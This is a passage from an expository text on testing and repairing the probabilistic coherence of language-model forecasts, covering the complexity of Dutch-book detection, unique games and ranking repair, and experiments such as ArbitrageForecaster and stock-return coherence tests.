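Suppose a model gives every clause a credence of 1. These credences are coherent exactly when the formula is satisfiable. If some world makes every clause true, the distribution that gives this world probability 1 also gives every clause probability 1. Conversely, if a distribution gives every clause probability 1, the probability that at least one clause is false is at most a sum of zeros, so some world must make all the clauses true. A program that could test any set of credences for coherence could therefore solve 3-SAT.

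For example, there are eight clauses that contain x, y and z, with each claim either negated or not. Every world makes exactly one of them false, so any seven can be true together but all eight cannot. A bettor who sells the model an eighth of a ticket on each clause collects $1 and pays out 87.5 cents, so the guaranteed profit is 1/8. In general, if $m$ clauses cannot all be true but any $m-1$ can, the guaranteed profit is exactly $1/m$. Selling $1/m$ of a ticket on each clause earns at least this much, and the earlier limit on conflicts that need all $m$ answers rules out a larger guaranteed profit.

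If every clause has only two parts, a program can quickly find any conflict, even a long one. A clause such as "x or y" means that y must be true if x is false, and the program can follow these implications until it reaches a contradiction. In 3-SAT, where each clause has three parts, ruling out one part still leaves two possibilities, so the number of cases to consider can double repeatedly.

George Georgakopoulos, Dimitris Kavvadias and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that deciding whether credences for logical formulas are coherent is NP-complete. The 3-SAT argument shows that the problem is NP-hard. As with likelihood comparisons, a proof of coherence is quick to check, because coherent credences for $m$ statements always fit some distribution over at most $m+1$ worlds.

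The forum post *Dutch book question* asks whether a polynomial-time algorithm can tell if a finite table of probabilities allows a Dutch book. The answer depends on what the table lists.

| Input | Difficulty of testing coherence |
|---|---|
| Every possible world, with the truth value of each statement in it | Efficient, by linear program |
| Clauses of two parts, all with credence 1 | Efficient, by following implications |
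| Clauses of up to two parts, with any credences | NP-complete |
| Clauses of three parts, all with credence 1 | NP-complete |

The third row follows from Pitowsky's result about claims and their pairwise conjunctions, because "A and B" is the negation of "not A or not B". The problem becomes hard as the number of statements and the claims they contain grows. A linear program can handle the roughly one million worlds of twenty independent claims, but not the roughly $10^{30}$ worlds of a hundred.

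### Using a solver to test credences

A MaxSAT solver can help test credences without listing every world. Finding the world in which a given set of bets does worst is a weighted MaxSAT problem. The solver tries to make the statements the bettor bet against true and the statements the bettor bet on false, with the stakes as weights. An algorithm can use a linear program to find the best bets against the worlds listed so far, then use the solver to find the world in which those bets do worst. It adds this world to the list and repeats both steps until no new world makes the result worse.

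With the three senators from earlier, for example, the model gives each pair an 80% chance of voting differently. The program starts with a world in which A and B differ, B and C differ, and A and C agree.

- **Round 1.** The best bet is against A and C differing, which earns 0.8 in this world. The solver finds a world in which A and C do differ, along with A and B, and the bet loses 0.2.
- **Round 2.** With both worlds listed, the best plan splits the stake between bets against "B and C differ" and "A and C differ", for a profit of 0.3 in each world. The solver finds the world in which both of these pairs differ, and the bets again lose 0.2.
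- **Round 3.** The best plan now bets a third of the stake against each pair. It earns about 0.133 in all three listed worlds, and more if the senators vote unanimously, so the program stops.

The result is the same guaranteed profit as before. The hardness result still applies, because the solver may take exponentially long and the program may need many rounds. But the method reduces the difficult part to a problem for which good software exists.

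### When nearly all the answers can hold

A model's answers usually contain some conflicts, and a developer wants to keep as many of the answers as possible. Finding the largest consistent subset can be much harder than checking whether all the answers are consistent.

Suppose a model's answers give the number of weekdays between various pairs of meetings, such as B being two days after A and C four days after B. If all the answers are consistent, a program can pick any day for A and work out the days of the other meetings. If 1% of the answers are wrong, different chains of answers may give different days for the same meeting, and the program can't tell from the answers alone which ones are wrong.

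This is an example of a unique game, a set of conditions on pairs of items in which each value for one item leaves exactly one allowed value for the other. If all the conditions can hold together, a program can find a solution by trying each value for one item and following the consequences. In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that the problem becomes hard when nearly all the conditions can hold together, but not all. Specifically, he conjectured that for any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, if each item has enough possible values, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the conditions can hold from games in which at most a share $\delta$ can.

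An OpenAI model proved the unique games conjecture, and OpenAI released the proof on 6 October 2026 with a version for the proof checker Lean. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the proof gives an efficient way to translate any 3-SAT formula into a unique game. If the formula is satisfiable, at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the game's conditions can hold together, and if it is unsatisfiable, at most a share $\delta$ can. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both set to 1%, a method that always satisfies more than 1% of the conditions when 99% are satisfiable would solve 3-SAT.

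The theorem also limits checks on small groups of answers. Any check on groups of a fixed size, including any fixed Sherali–Adams level, takes polynomial time. Unless P equals NP, no such check can always distinguish a set of answers that is nearly all right from one that is nearly all wrong. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes a similar consequence for semidefinite programming, a more powerful relative of linear programming, where doing even slightly better than the standard semidefinite approximation is NP-hard for many optimisation problems.

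Even answers about yes-or-no votes are hard to repair. Suppose a model predicts, for many pairs of senators, that the two will vote differently. A program can quickly check whether all of these answers can be true by assigning one senator a vote, giving the opposite vote to everyone paired with that senator, and continuing from there. If they can't all be true, the developer might look for the votes that contradict the fewest answers. The *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a direct proof that getting within any fixed factor of this minimum is NP-hard. For instance, unless P equals NP, no efficient method can guarantee that its votes contradict at most a hundred times as many answers as necessary.

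### Ranking with missing comparisons

The same contrast appears in rankings. If a set of pairwise preferences has no cycle, a program can quickly find a ranking that fits all of them. At each step, it takes an option that the agent doesn't rank below any other remaining option and places it next. If there are cycles, the natural repair is the ranking that fits as many preferences as possible.

Fitting half of the comparisons is trivial, because any ranking that fits fewer than half will fit more than half when reversed. In *Beating the Random Ordering Is Hard*, Venkatesan Guruswami and colleagues (2011) proved that guaranteeing anything noticeably better is NP-hard if the unique games conjecture is true. The result no longer depends on that conjecture. Unless P equals NP, no efficient method can distinguish, for any small $\varepsilon$, a set of comparisons in which one ranking fits a share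 $1-\varepsilon$ from a set in which no ranking fits more than $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$.

Together, the two theorems give a way to convert a 3-SAT formula into a set of comparisons. If the formula is satisfiable, some ranking fits at least 99% of the comparisons. If not, no ranking fits more than 51%. A method that could always find a ranking that fits more than 51% whenever one that fits 99% exists could therefore be used to determine whether the formula is satisfiable. Guruswami and colleagues proved similar results for conditions on more than two options. For example, a random ranking satisfies a third of conditions such as "B ranks between A and C", and guaranteeing noticeably more is NP-hard.

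A developer might instead remove as few options as possible until no cycle remains. The *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a proof that getting within any fixed factor of that minimum is NP-hard too, and a standard translation extends the result to removing comparisons. Efficient methods still help if conflicts are rare enough. Paul Seymour's 1995 method exceeds the minimum number of removed comparisons by at most a factor that grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of options.

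These results depend on missing comparisons. When the agent has compared every pair, finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest preferences is still NP-hard, but good approximations are available. Nir Ailon, Moses Charikar and Alantha Newman gave a simple one in 2005. Their algorithm picks an option at random, places every option that beats it above and every option that loses to it below, and then repeats this within each part. The ranking contradicts a preference only if the two options form a cycle of three with the randomly picked option that separated them. On average, it contradicts at most three times as many preferences as the best possible ranking does.

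Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy improved this in 2007. For any fixed $\varepsilon>0$, their method finds, in polynomial time, a ranking that contradicts at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the minimum number of preferences. The running time grows quickly as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, which limits the guarantee's practical use.

Missing comparisons therefore affect repair as well as detection. Studies that skip most pairs to save computation lose the guarantee of a nearly optimal ranking, although their data may not resemble the worst case.

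### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness does not determine how quickly the running time must grow. Until October 2026, many researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. Under this hypothesis, for some $c>0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ on formulas with $n$ claims.

OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, with a proof in Lean. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time. For clauses of any fixed length, the algorithm decides whether a formula with $n$ claims and $m$ clauses is satisfiable in time

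$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\,2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another subexponential-time algorithm, which an internal Claude model found on 16 October without human input. Both algorithms also count the ways to satisfy the formula.

Subexponential time can still be far longer than polynomial time. The fraction $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks so slowly that, with logarithms to base 2, it is still about 0.97 for a million claims. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the running time above tries every possibility on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store.

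The refutation therefore removes an argument about worst-case running times but does not make coherence tests faster in practice. The 3-SAT argument relied on the hypothesis to conclude that testing coherence takes exponential time in the number of claims, so that conclusion no longer follows. Other conclusions lose the same support, such as the lower bound on the time needed to find $k$ mutually connected points in a large network, though Fortnow points out that they may still be true.

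The theorem that testing coherence is NP-complete does not depend on the hypothesis, and neither do the results on unique games and rankings. They rule out polynomial-time methods unless P equals NP. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in November 2026, according to *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026). *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) concluded that OpenAI's earlier release, which included the unique games proof, did not bring an answer any closer.

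The new algorithm does not automatically speed up tests of intermediate credences either. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for some other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating the usual proof that credences are coherent has the same problem. The proof lists up to $m+1$ worlds for $m$ statements, so a formula for it needs roughly $m$ times as many variables as there are claims, or around $n^2$ if there are about as many statements as claims. The new algorithm would then take longer than a linear program over all $2^n$ worlds.

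### Worst cases and typical cases

All these hardness results concern the worst case. They imply that any efficient method must fail on some inputs if P does not equal NP, but not that it will fail on a particular model's answers. In *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow observes that current tools can often solve or closely approximate practical instances of NP-complete problems, and he treats NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches rather than give up.

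Most modern solvers for such problems use conflict-driven clause learning. The solver guesses a truth value, works out what follows, and continues until it finds a solution or reaches a contradiction. If it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the guesses that caused it, adds a clause that forbids that combination, and goes back to an earlier guess. One contradiction can therefore rule out a huge number of worlds. Fortnow expects that no version of the new subexponential algorithm will ever beat these solvers in practice.

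RC2, the MaxSAT solver in ConCoRD, builds on this method. It first tries to satisfy every condition. If that fails, it finds a group of conditions that cannot all hold, allows one of them to fail with a penalty, and tries again. The group can be any size, so the solver can find a conflict among twenty statements without checking every group of twenty.

Mitchell and colleagues report that RC2 took less than 20 milliseconds per question on average in each of their three tasks, but they set a time limit because the solver could not find a solution efficiently for one batch of questions. Small problems can also take too long. Random 3-SAT formulas with about 4.27 clauses per claim are known to be hard, and proving that one has no solution can be very slow with only a few hundred claims. A solver that runs out of time has not determined whether the answers are coherent.

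Real sets of answers are usually easier to repair because most of their relations are short implications and exclusions within small topics. For the questions in BeliefBank and ConCoRD, finding the relations is harder than solving for the best answers. In the task with the slowest average solving time, RC2 took less than a tenth of the time needed to run the two language models. A BeliefBank problem with 150 statements has 11,175 pairs but 551,300 triples, so a detector that also looked for three-way conflicts would have about fifty times as many groups to judge.

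## Language-model forecasters corrected one rule at a time

Using a solver to repair a large set of probability forecasts all at once is hard. An easier method is to correct each forecast against a few related ones, using one rule at a time. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini in a paper at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. The corrected forecasts broke the chosen rule less but often broke other rules more.

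### Ten checks and 5,000 groups of questions

Five of the ten checks are the rules for negation, paraphrase, implication, conjunction, and conjunction with disjunction. The table gives the other five. In it, $c(Q\mid P)$ is the credence in Q given that P is true.

| Check | What the credences must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Disjunction | $c(P\text{ or }Q)$ is at least the larger of $c(P)$ and $c(Q)$, and at most $c(P)+c(Q)$ |
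| Separate parts | $c(P\text{ or }Q)=c(P)+c(Q\text{ and not }P)$ |
| Conditional | $c(P)\,c(Q\mid P)=c(P\text{ and }Q)$ |
| Chained conditional | $c(P)\,c(Q\mid P)\,c(R\mid P\text{ and }Q)=c(P\text{ and }Q\text{ and }R)$ |
| Expected evidence | $c(P)=c(P\mid Q)\,c(Q)+c(P\mid\text{not }Q)\,(1-c(Q))$ |

A forecaster can pass seven of these ten checks without any knowledge of the events, by answering 50% to every question. It fails only "separate parts" and the two conditional checks. One of the conditional checks requires 25% for "P and Q" when the answers for P and for "Q given P" are both 50%.

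Of the base questions, 242 came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and language models wrote the other 1,000 from news articles. Combining two at random can produce nonsense, such as a question about SpaceX's value given a rise in Sri Lanka's rice production. A model therefore scored 2,000 candidate combinations for relevance, and Paleka and colleagues kept the most relevant. Most forecasters answered 500 groups of questions for each check, or 5,000 groups in total.

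The forecasters used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1, o1-mini and o1-preview. These models all date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable.

### The arbitrage metric

Paleka and colleagues measure violations with a different kind of bet from the one behind the guaranteed profit. They imagine a market that opens at the model's credences. A trader who moves a price from $c$ to $p$ earns $\log(p/c)$ if the statement is true and $\log\frac{1-p}{1-c}$ if it is false. The arbitrage metric is the most that a trader can be sure of earning on the whole group. For a statement with credence $a$ and its negation with credence $b$, it equals

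$$V=-2\log\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)b}\right).$$

Credences of 50% in a statement and 60% in its negation score about 0.01 on the arbitrage metric, and a group fails the check if it scores at least that much. Credences of 99% and 11% also add up to 110%, but they score 0.057. Both pairs allow the same guaranteed profit, but the metric is more sensitive near 0% and 100%. A credence of 11% in the negation implies odds of about 8 to 1 for the statement, while a credence of 99% in the statement implies odds of 99 to 1.

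The threshold allows for noise in the model's answers, but it also lets small errors accumulate. If a model answers three paraphrases of one question with 50%, 59% and 68%, each neighbouring pair passes, even though the first and last answers are 18 points apart.

Even with this tolerance, o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks and 56% of the paraphrase checks on the forecasting-site questions. It failed only 24% of the conjunction checks, which allow a range of answers.

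More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate, as measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Across forecasters, the correlation between the Brier score and the average violation was 0.62 on the site questions and 0.49 on the news questions. For the conditional check alone it was 0.92 and 0.71, but for negation on the news questions it was −0.36. Paleka and colleagues note that better models may be better at both forecasting and staying consistent, so the correlation doesn't show that making a forecaster more consistent would make it more accurate.

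### ArbitrageForecaster

To test this, they built a system called ArbitrageForecaster. It answers a question in three steps:

1. It writes related questions that should obey a chosen rule with the original, such as its negation.
2. It asks the base model each question separately.
3. It finds the consistent credences to which the trader would move the prices, and returns the one for the original question.

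The system applies the same local constraints as consistency training, but it corrects the model's answers at inference time and never changes the model's weights.

Correcting a group makes the answers within it consistent, but the system's answers to different questions may still be inconsistent because each comes from a different group. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with paraphrases. Suppose the base model gives a question a probability of 0.5, a paraphrase of it 0.6, and a paraphrase of that paraphrase 0.7. For two paraphrases, the correction averages their log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Asked the original question, the system averages 0.5 and 0.6 this way and returns about 0.55, but asked the first paraphrase, it averages 0.6 and 0.7 and returns about 0.65.

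The two answers are still ten points apart, as they were before the correction, and the pair still fails the check. Correcting all three answers together would give about 0.60 for each.

Another option is to repeat the correction, treating the corrected forecaster as the new base model. Let $\ell_i$ be the log-odds of the model's answer to the $i$-th paraphrase in the chain, with $\ell_0$ for the original. After $r$ rounds, the log-odds for the original question are

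$$\frac{1}{2^r}\sum_{i=0}^{r}\binom{r}{i}\,\ell_i.$$

Each round brings in one more paraphrase. Paleka and colleagues prove that the inconsistency shrinks to zero if the log-odds along the chain converge. If the log-odds instead kept rising by the same amount at each step, no number of rounds would remove the inconsistency. Negation is easier because negating a question twice usually gives back nearly the same question, so the system corrects P and "not P" using almost the same pair of answers.

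Correcting one question with all ten checks takes 49 model calls, and repeating the correction for $r$ rounds takes $49^r$. Even with GPT-4o mini, Paleka and colleagues estimated that each question would cost about 2 cents for one round and $2,500 for four. Repeating the conditional checks would also produce conditions on conditional statements, which have no standard meaning in probability theory. For these reasons, Paleka and colleagues tested only negation, paraphrase, the two together, and expected evidence.

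### Gains on one rule and losses on others

Repeated correction worked well on the rules it targeted. The table shows the share of checks that GPT-4o mini failed on the news questions.

| Rounds | Negation, corrected alone | Paraphrase, corrected alone | Negation, both corrected | Paraphrase, both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 27% | 43% | 27% |
| 1 | 33% | 22% | 30% | 17% |
| 2 | 22% | 11% | 18% | 7% |
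| 3 | 11% | 6% | 9% | 2% |
| 4 | 9% | 3% | 6% | 2% |

Paleka and colleagues were cautiously optimistic about correcting for more rules together, because correcting for paraphrases did not undo the gains on negation. The effects on other rules were less encouraging. The next table gives the average violation after four rounds of each correction. For expected evidence, the system made four corrections in a row, each with a new question as evidence.

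| Measure | Uncorrected | Negation | Paraphrase | Both | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Separate parts | 0.053 | 0.107 | 0.048 | 0.083 | 0.035 |
| Conditional | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| Chained conditional | 0.084 | 0.136 | 0.079 | 0.115 | 0.044 |
| Average of all ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
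| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Correcting for negation alone made the forecasts less consistent overall and less accurate. The share of conjunction checks that failed rose from 20% to 65%.

Correcting one rule can break another, as a made-up case shows. Suppose a model gives P 20%, "not P" 75%, "P and Q" 10%, and "not both P and Q" 50%. Neither negation pair adds up to 100%, but the conjunction rule holds, since "P and Q" is less likely than P. Correcting for negation raises P to about 22%, between its original 20% and the 25% implied by "not P". It raises "P and Q" to 25%, between its original 10% and the 50% implied by its negation. Both negation pairs now add up to 100%, but "P and Q" has become more likely than P.

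The expected-evidence correction did better. The average violation fell on all ten checks and the Brier score improved, but the share of failed negation checks rose from 43% to 53%. Paleka and colleagues do not count this as clear evidence of a general benefit, and conclude that correcting one rule does not reliably improve accuracy or consistency with the other rules.

### Training on outcomes instead

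A developer can also train a model for accuracy and hope that consistency follows. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on about 52,000 questions that language models wrote from news articles. A typical question is who will become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. The model names one answer and gives a probability $q$ that it is right. The reward is $2-(1-q)^2$ if the answer is right and $-q^2$ if it is wrong. The training also used 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, with the Brier score as the reward, and neither reward depended on consistency.

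Chandak and colleagues then ran Paleka and colleagues' ten checks on questions about events up to 2028. The average arbitrage violation fell by 15%, from 0.031 to 0.026. It fell on nine of the ten checks, including by 75% for conjunction and 67% for implication, but rose by 46% for negation, the simplest rule. A second measure, which compares each violation with the error expected from random sampling, fell by only 4%. The paper's main text reports larger improvements of 44% and 19%, but these do not match its table of results.

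Andrews cites this experiment as a case where training reduced violations without targeting consistency. The training did reduce violations on average, but the effect was modest and the result comes from one small model.

Theory gives good reason to expect some effect. For any set of incoherent credences, some coherent set has a better Brier score whatever happens. If a model gives both major parties a 60% chance of winning an election, lowering both to 50% improves its average score by at least 0.01 in every outcome. The improvement is guaranteed because the nearest coherent point is closer than the incoherent point to every corner of the coherent region.

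However, the guaranteed improvement shrinks with the square of the correction. With ten candidates at 1/9 each, lowering every credence to 1/10 guarantees an average improvement of only $(1/90)^2$, or about 0.00012. Random variation in the outcomes would easily hide this difference during training. Rewarding accuracy therefore puts some pressure on a model to remove large contradictions between two answers, but almost none to remove a conflict made up of small errors across many answers.

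Accuracy training had better side effects than correcting for negation. The negation correction increased both the average violation and the Brier score. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different models and questions. Neither experiment can show that all the forecasts are jointly coherent. That would require a test of every possible bet on a set of events, such as the one Andrews and Sarkar use.

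### Calibration without coherence

Developers often judge a model's confidence by its calibration, which means checking that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives 70% confidence are right. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) points out that a model can be calibrated by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The paper's set of tests, CoherenceBench, also measures whether confidence obeys the rules of probability.

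One test uses questions that take two steps, such as "Where was the director of this film born?" If the question names the director, only the second step remains, so confidence should not fall. Matta and colleagues estimated confidence by sampling 16 answers from a Qwen model and measuring how many agreed. By this measure, the model was less confident on the easier question 31% of the time. When they used the model's own confidence reports instead, they found few violations, but only because the model reported nearly 100% confidence on almost every question.

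Matta and colleagues conclude that common ways of improving calibration leave violations of the probability rules unchanged, but their detailed results are more mixed. A version of Llama-3.1-70B trained further on human ratings had a lower calibration error than the original (0.325 instead of 0.365) but did 15% worse on a test of the conjunction rule. Asking a smaller Llama model to think step by step reduced its calibration error by 22% and its conjunction error by 41%, but barely changed how much its confidence depended on wording. These comparisons used only 200 questions per test. They also measured credence indirectly, by agreement between samples, so some violations may come from the measurement.

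In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou compare accuracy training with training directly on consistency. They adversarially trained one model with a penalty for four kinds of Dutch book and fine-tuned another on the Brier score. The model trained against Dutch books became more coherent, both on questions like those in its training and on different ones. Accuracy training therefore does not replace consistency training.

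### Correcting related forecasts together

Newer models handle some of these rules better. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most of the models it tested correctly identified when outcomes exclude or imply one another. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the rule behind the expected-evidence check. Two were within about 2 percentage points of coherence on average, but three were persistently incoherent, by amounts that varied from question to question. Longer reasoning was not associated with better coherence.

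Separate forecasts can still conflict badly. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) started with a GPT-5.1 forecaster that searches the news. Its mean squared error on the negation rule was 0.047, or a typical gap of about 22 percentage points.

Yuan and colleagues' method corrects a small cluster of forecasts together. For each question, a language model writes the negation, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of questions in which each implies the next. GPT-5.1 answers them all. A smaller model then reads every answer in the cluster and the reasoning behind it, and revises each forecast. They trained this smaller model to produce forecasts that are accurate, consistent, and close to the originals.

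| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of the negation and alternatives rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten runs of GPT-5.1 | −6.6% | −42% |
| Moving to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without this training | +4.0% | −100% |

The last two methods removed every violation but improved accuracy much less, or even reduced it. When two forecasts conflict, the wrong one cannot be identified from the numbers alone, but the reasoning may show that one did not account for an important news story. Without the reasoning, the trained model's improvement in Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. The result for ten runs also suggests that some of ArbitrageForecaster's gains came from averaging noisy answers rather than enforcing a rule.

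Yuan and colleagues show that consistency and accuracy can improve together, but only within each cluster, which contains one original question and the variants written for it. Two related questions from a user about the same election go into separate clusters, and the method never compares them. Yuan and colleagues report that cost and running time prevent them from reconciling large numbers of related forecasts.

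## Stock forecasts tested against every possible bet

Andrews and Sarkar tested whole sets of forecasts by searching for the best combination of bets on all of them at once. They used forecasts of stock returns because the logical relations between such events follow from their definitions, so no language model has to write the related questions or judge whether they are related.

### The design

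The test covered 50 trading dates drawn from August to December 2025, with two stocks for each date, giving 100 stock-days. For each, a model received the stock's previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, but not the company's name. It then forecast the next day's return on the same scale. Returns fall into four bins: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or more. For a stock with a standard deviation of 2%, the top bin is a rise of at least 2%.

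Four bins can form 16 events, such as "the return lands in one of the two middle bins". The models gave a probability for each of the 14 events that were neither impossible nor certain. Each question went to a separate session with no access to the other questions or answers, as when different users ask related questions. A linear program then calculated the guaranteed profit over all 14 answers.

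In one particularly incoherent case, the model gave a 0.4000 chance of a return from −1 to 0, a 0.3833 chance of one from 0 to 1, and a 0.8167 chance of one from −1 to 1. The two smaller numbers should add up to the largest, but they add up to 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sell the model a third of a ticket on the wide one. If the return lands between −1 and 1, one of the bought tickets pays exactly what the bettor owes on the sold one. Otherwise no ticket pays. Either way, the bettor keeps the difference in price:

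$$\frac{0.8167-0.4000-0.3833}{3}=\frac{0.0334}{3}\approx 0.0111.$$

Raising the two smaller credences by 0.0111 and lowering the largest by the same amount would remove this conflict. The linear program found no better bet using the other 11 answers.

This conflict involves only three answers, so a local check could also find it. Local checks could find any incoherence in the one-day test, because the model gives a credence for every event and any incoherence therefore breaks the addition rule somewhere. The linear program is still useful because small errors can add up. Suppose the answers for the two lower bins total one percentage point more than the answer for "either lower bin", the same is true of the upper bins, and the answers for "either lower bin" and "either upper bin" total 101%. Each error is only one point, but the four bins total 103%. A bettor who sells a quarter of a ticket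 on each bin makes 0.0075, more than they could make by exploiting any one of the three errors alone.

### Results across 15 models

Most of the experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that came out shortly before the first date. The guaranteed profit from its forecasts averaged 0.0021, or about a fifth of a cent per dollar staked, and was at least 0.01 on six of the 100 stock-days. Rounding cannot explain this, because the model reported four decimal places, which allows a profit of at most 0.00005. Random variation explains little of it, since 95% of the answers were identical across five runs and averaging the runs reduced the profit only modestly.

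The other 14 models each answered the questions once. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15, and Mistral Small 3.2 was the least, with an average profit of 0.199. To make Mistral's answers coherent, at least one credence per stock-day would have to move by about 20 percentage points on average.

Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. The least accurate model did slightly worse than a forecaster that gave every bin a 25% chance, which would be perfectly coherent and score 0.214 whatever happened. The models' rankings by coherence and accuracy were still similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. As with the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, this correlation doesn't show that making a model more coherent would make it more accurate. Some of the models may also have seen the actual returns in training, which would improve their accuracy scores.

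The guaranteed profit does not depend on outcomes, so the test works on forecasts that nobody can score yet. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about single trading days two, five and ten years ahead. The average profits were between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the average for next-day forecasts.

### Adding joint questions

In the two-stock experiment, GPT-OSS-120B received the histories of both stocks. It answered the 14 questions about each stock and 16 joint questions, such as how likely stock A is to land in its lowest bin and stock B in its highest.

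Without the joint questions, nothing logically connects the answers about one stock to those about the other. The bettor then does best by staking everything on the stock with the more incoherent answers, so the profit is the larger of the two separate profits. Adding the joint questions raised the average profit by 0.0024, more than the entire average profit in the one-stock test.

Questions linking several days had a similar effect. The comparison is reliable only between sets with the same forecast horizon, because every prompt mentioned how many days ahead to consider, and that number alone changed the answers. For instance, next-day forecasts were more coherent when the prompt mentioned three days than when it mentioned two.

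Questions about three days can lead to the same kind of conflict as in the example of the three senators. The model has to estimate the probability that one day brings a large move, up or down, and another does not. If it assigns too high a probability to such a difference for every pair of days, its answers about any two days can be coherent while its answers about all three are not. Andrews and Sarkar do not report how many answers their best Dutch books combined, so it is unclear how often such conflicts occurred.

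### The same number of questions, linked more tightly

Adding questions can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it, so some of these increases may come only from having more answers. Andrews and Sarkar therefore compared sets of equal size. In the two-stock version, each set has four questions about one stock, one for each bin, and four joint questions. The table shows an example of each design, where A1 means that stock A lands in bin 1.

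| Design | Joint questions | What the joint answers must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersed | A1 and B1, A2 and B2, A3 and B3, A4 and B4 | Each is at most the credence in its own bin for A |
| Linked | A1 and B1, A1 and B2, A1 and B3, A1 and B4 | The four add up to the credence in A1 |

The average profit was 0.00097 higher for the linked sets. Across all the sets, both designs use the same joint questions equally often. Comparing one joint answer with one single-stock answer would therefore reveal the same errors in both designs, so most of the difference must come from the sum, which involves five answers.

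Suppose a model gives A1 a 40% chance and each of the four joint events 8%. Any four of these five answers are coherent. If one joint answer is missing, that event can have the remaining 16%, and if the answer for A1 is missing, A1 can have a 32% chance. All five together are incoherent, because the joint events add up to 32% instead of 40%. The gap of eight percentage points is spread over five bets, so the guaranteed profit is 0.08/5 = 0.016. None of Paleka and colleagues' ten checks could find this conflict, since they compare at most four answers.

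In the two-day version, two joint answers in each linked set must add up to a third, and the average profit was 0.0021 higher than for the dispersed sets. These results show that the errors remain when the number of questions is fixed, and that some depend on how several answers add up. They do not show that linked questions are harder for the model, because any forecaster with slightly inaccurate answers would do worse on a set with an extra equation to satisfy.

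### Asking all 14 questions at once

GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence nearly disappeared when it received all 14 next-day questions in a single prompt, leaving about as much as rounding could produce. Asking about an event and its negation together also reduced the profit, but pairing events with weaker logical relations increased it. The improvement therefore seems to depend on which questions appear together as well as how many.

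Other changes to the prompt made the separate answers worse. Adding a news headline about the company or instructions to start from the frequencies of past returns increased the profit. Irrelevant notes could increase it tenfold. One of the most harmful notes came from a user with no forecasting knowledge whose "gut says the probability is around 70%". This note accompanied both the question about an event and the question about its negation. It may have increased the profit by pulling both answers towards 70%, so that they added up to more than 100%.

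Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar contrast with questions about politics, business and other current events. They gave three models 30 groups of questions that tested negation, paraphrase, or thresholds that should be less likely to be met as they rise. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas on a certain date, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. For almost every combination of model and rule, more than half the groups contained a contradiction. When the models answered each group within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one group in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the basic rules of probability but have no lasting set of beliefs shared across conversations.

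This suggests that, when all the related questions fit into one prompt, models could become more coherent by working through related events before answering. Andrews and Sarkar propose training them to do so. However, the result comes from one model and only 14 closely related events. Kotawala (2026) found that telling models about the full set of alternatives either did not help or made things worse in systems that combine several model calls.

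A question's format can also produce coherence by itself. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested a model that returns probabilities for fixed answer options. When the model was asked about three mutually exclusive outcomes in separate yes-or-no questions, its probabilities added up to more than 100%, by an average of 14 percentage points. A single multiple-choice question avoids this because its format forces the probabilities to add up to 100%. But the yes-or-no and multiple-choice probabilities for the same outcome still differed by 9 points on average.

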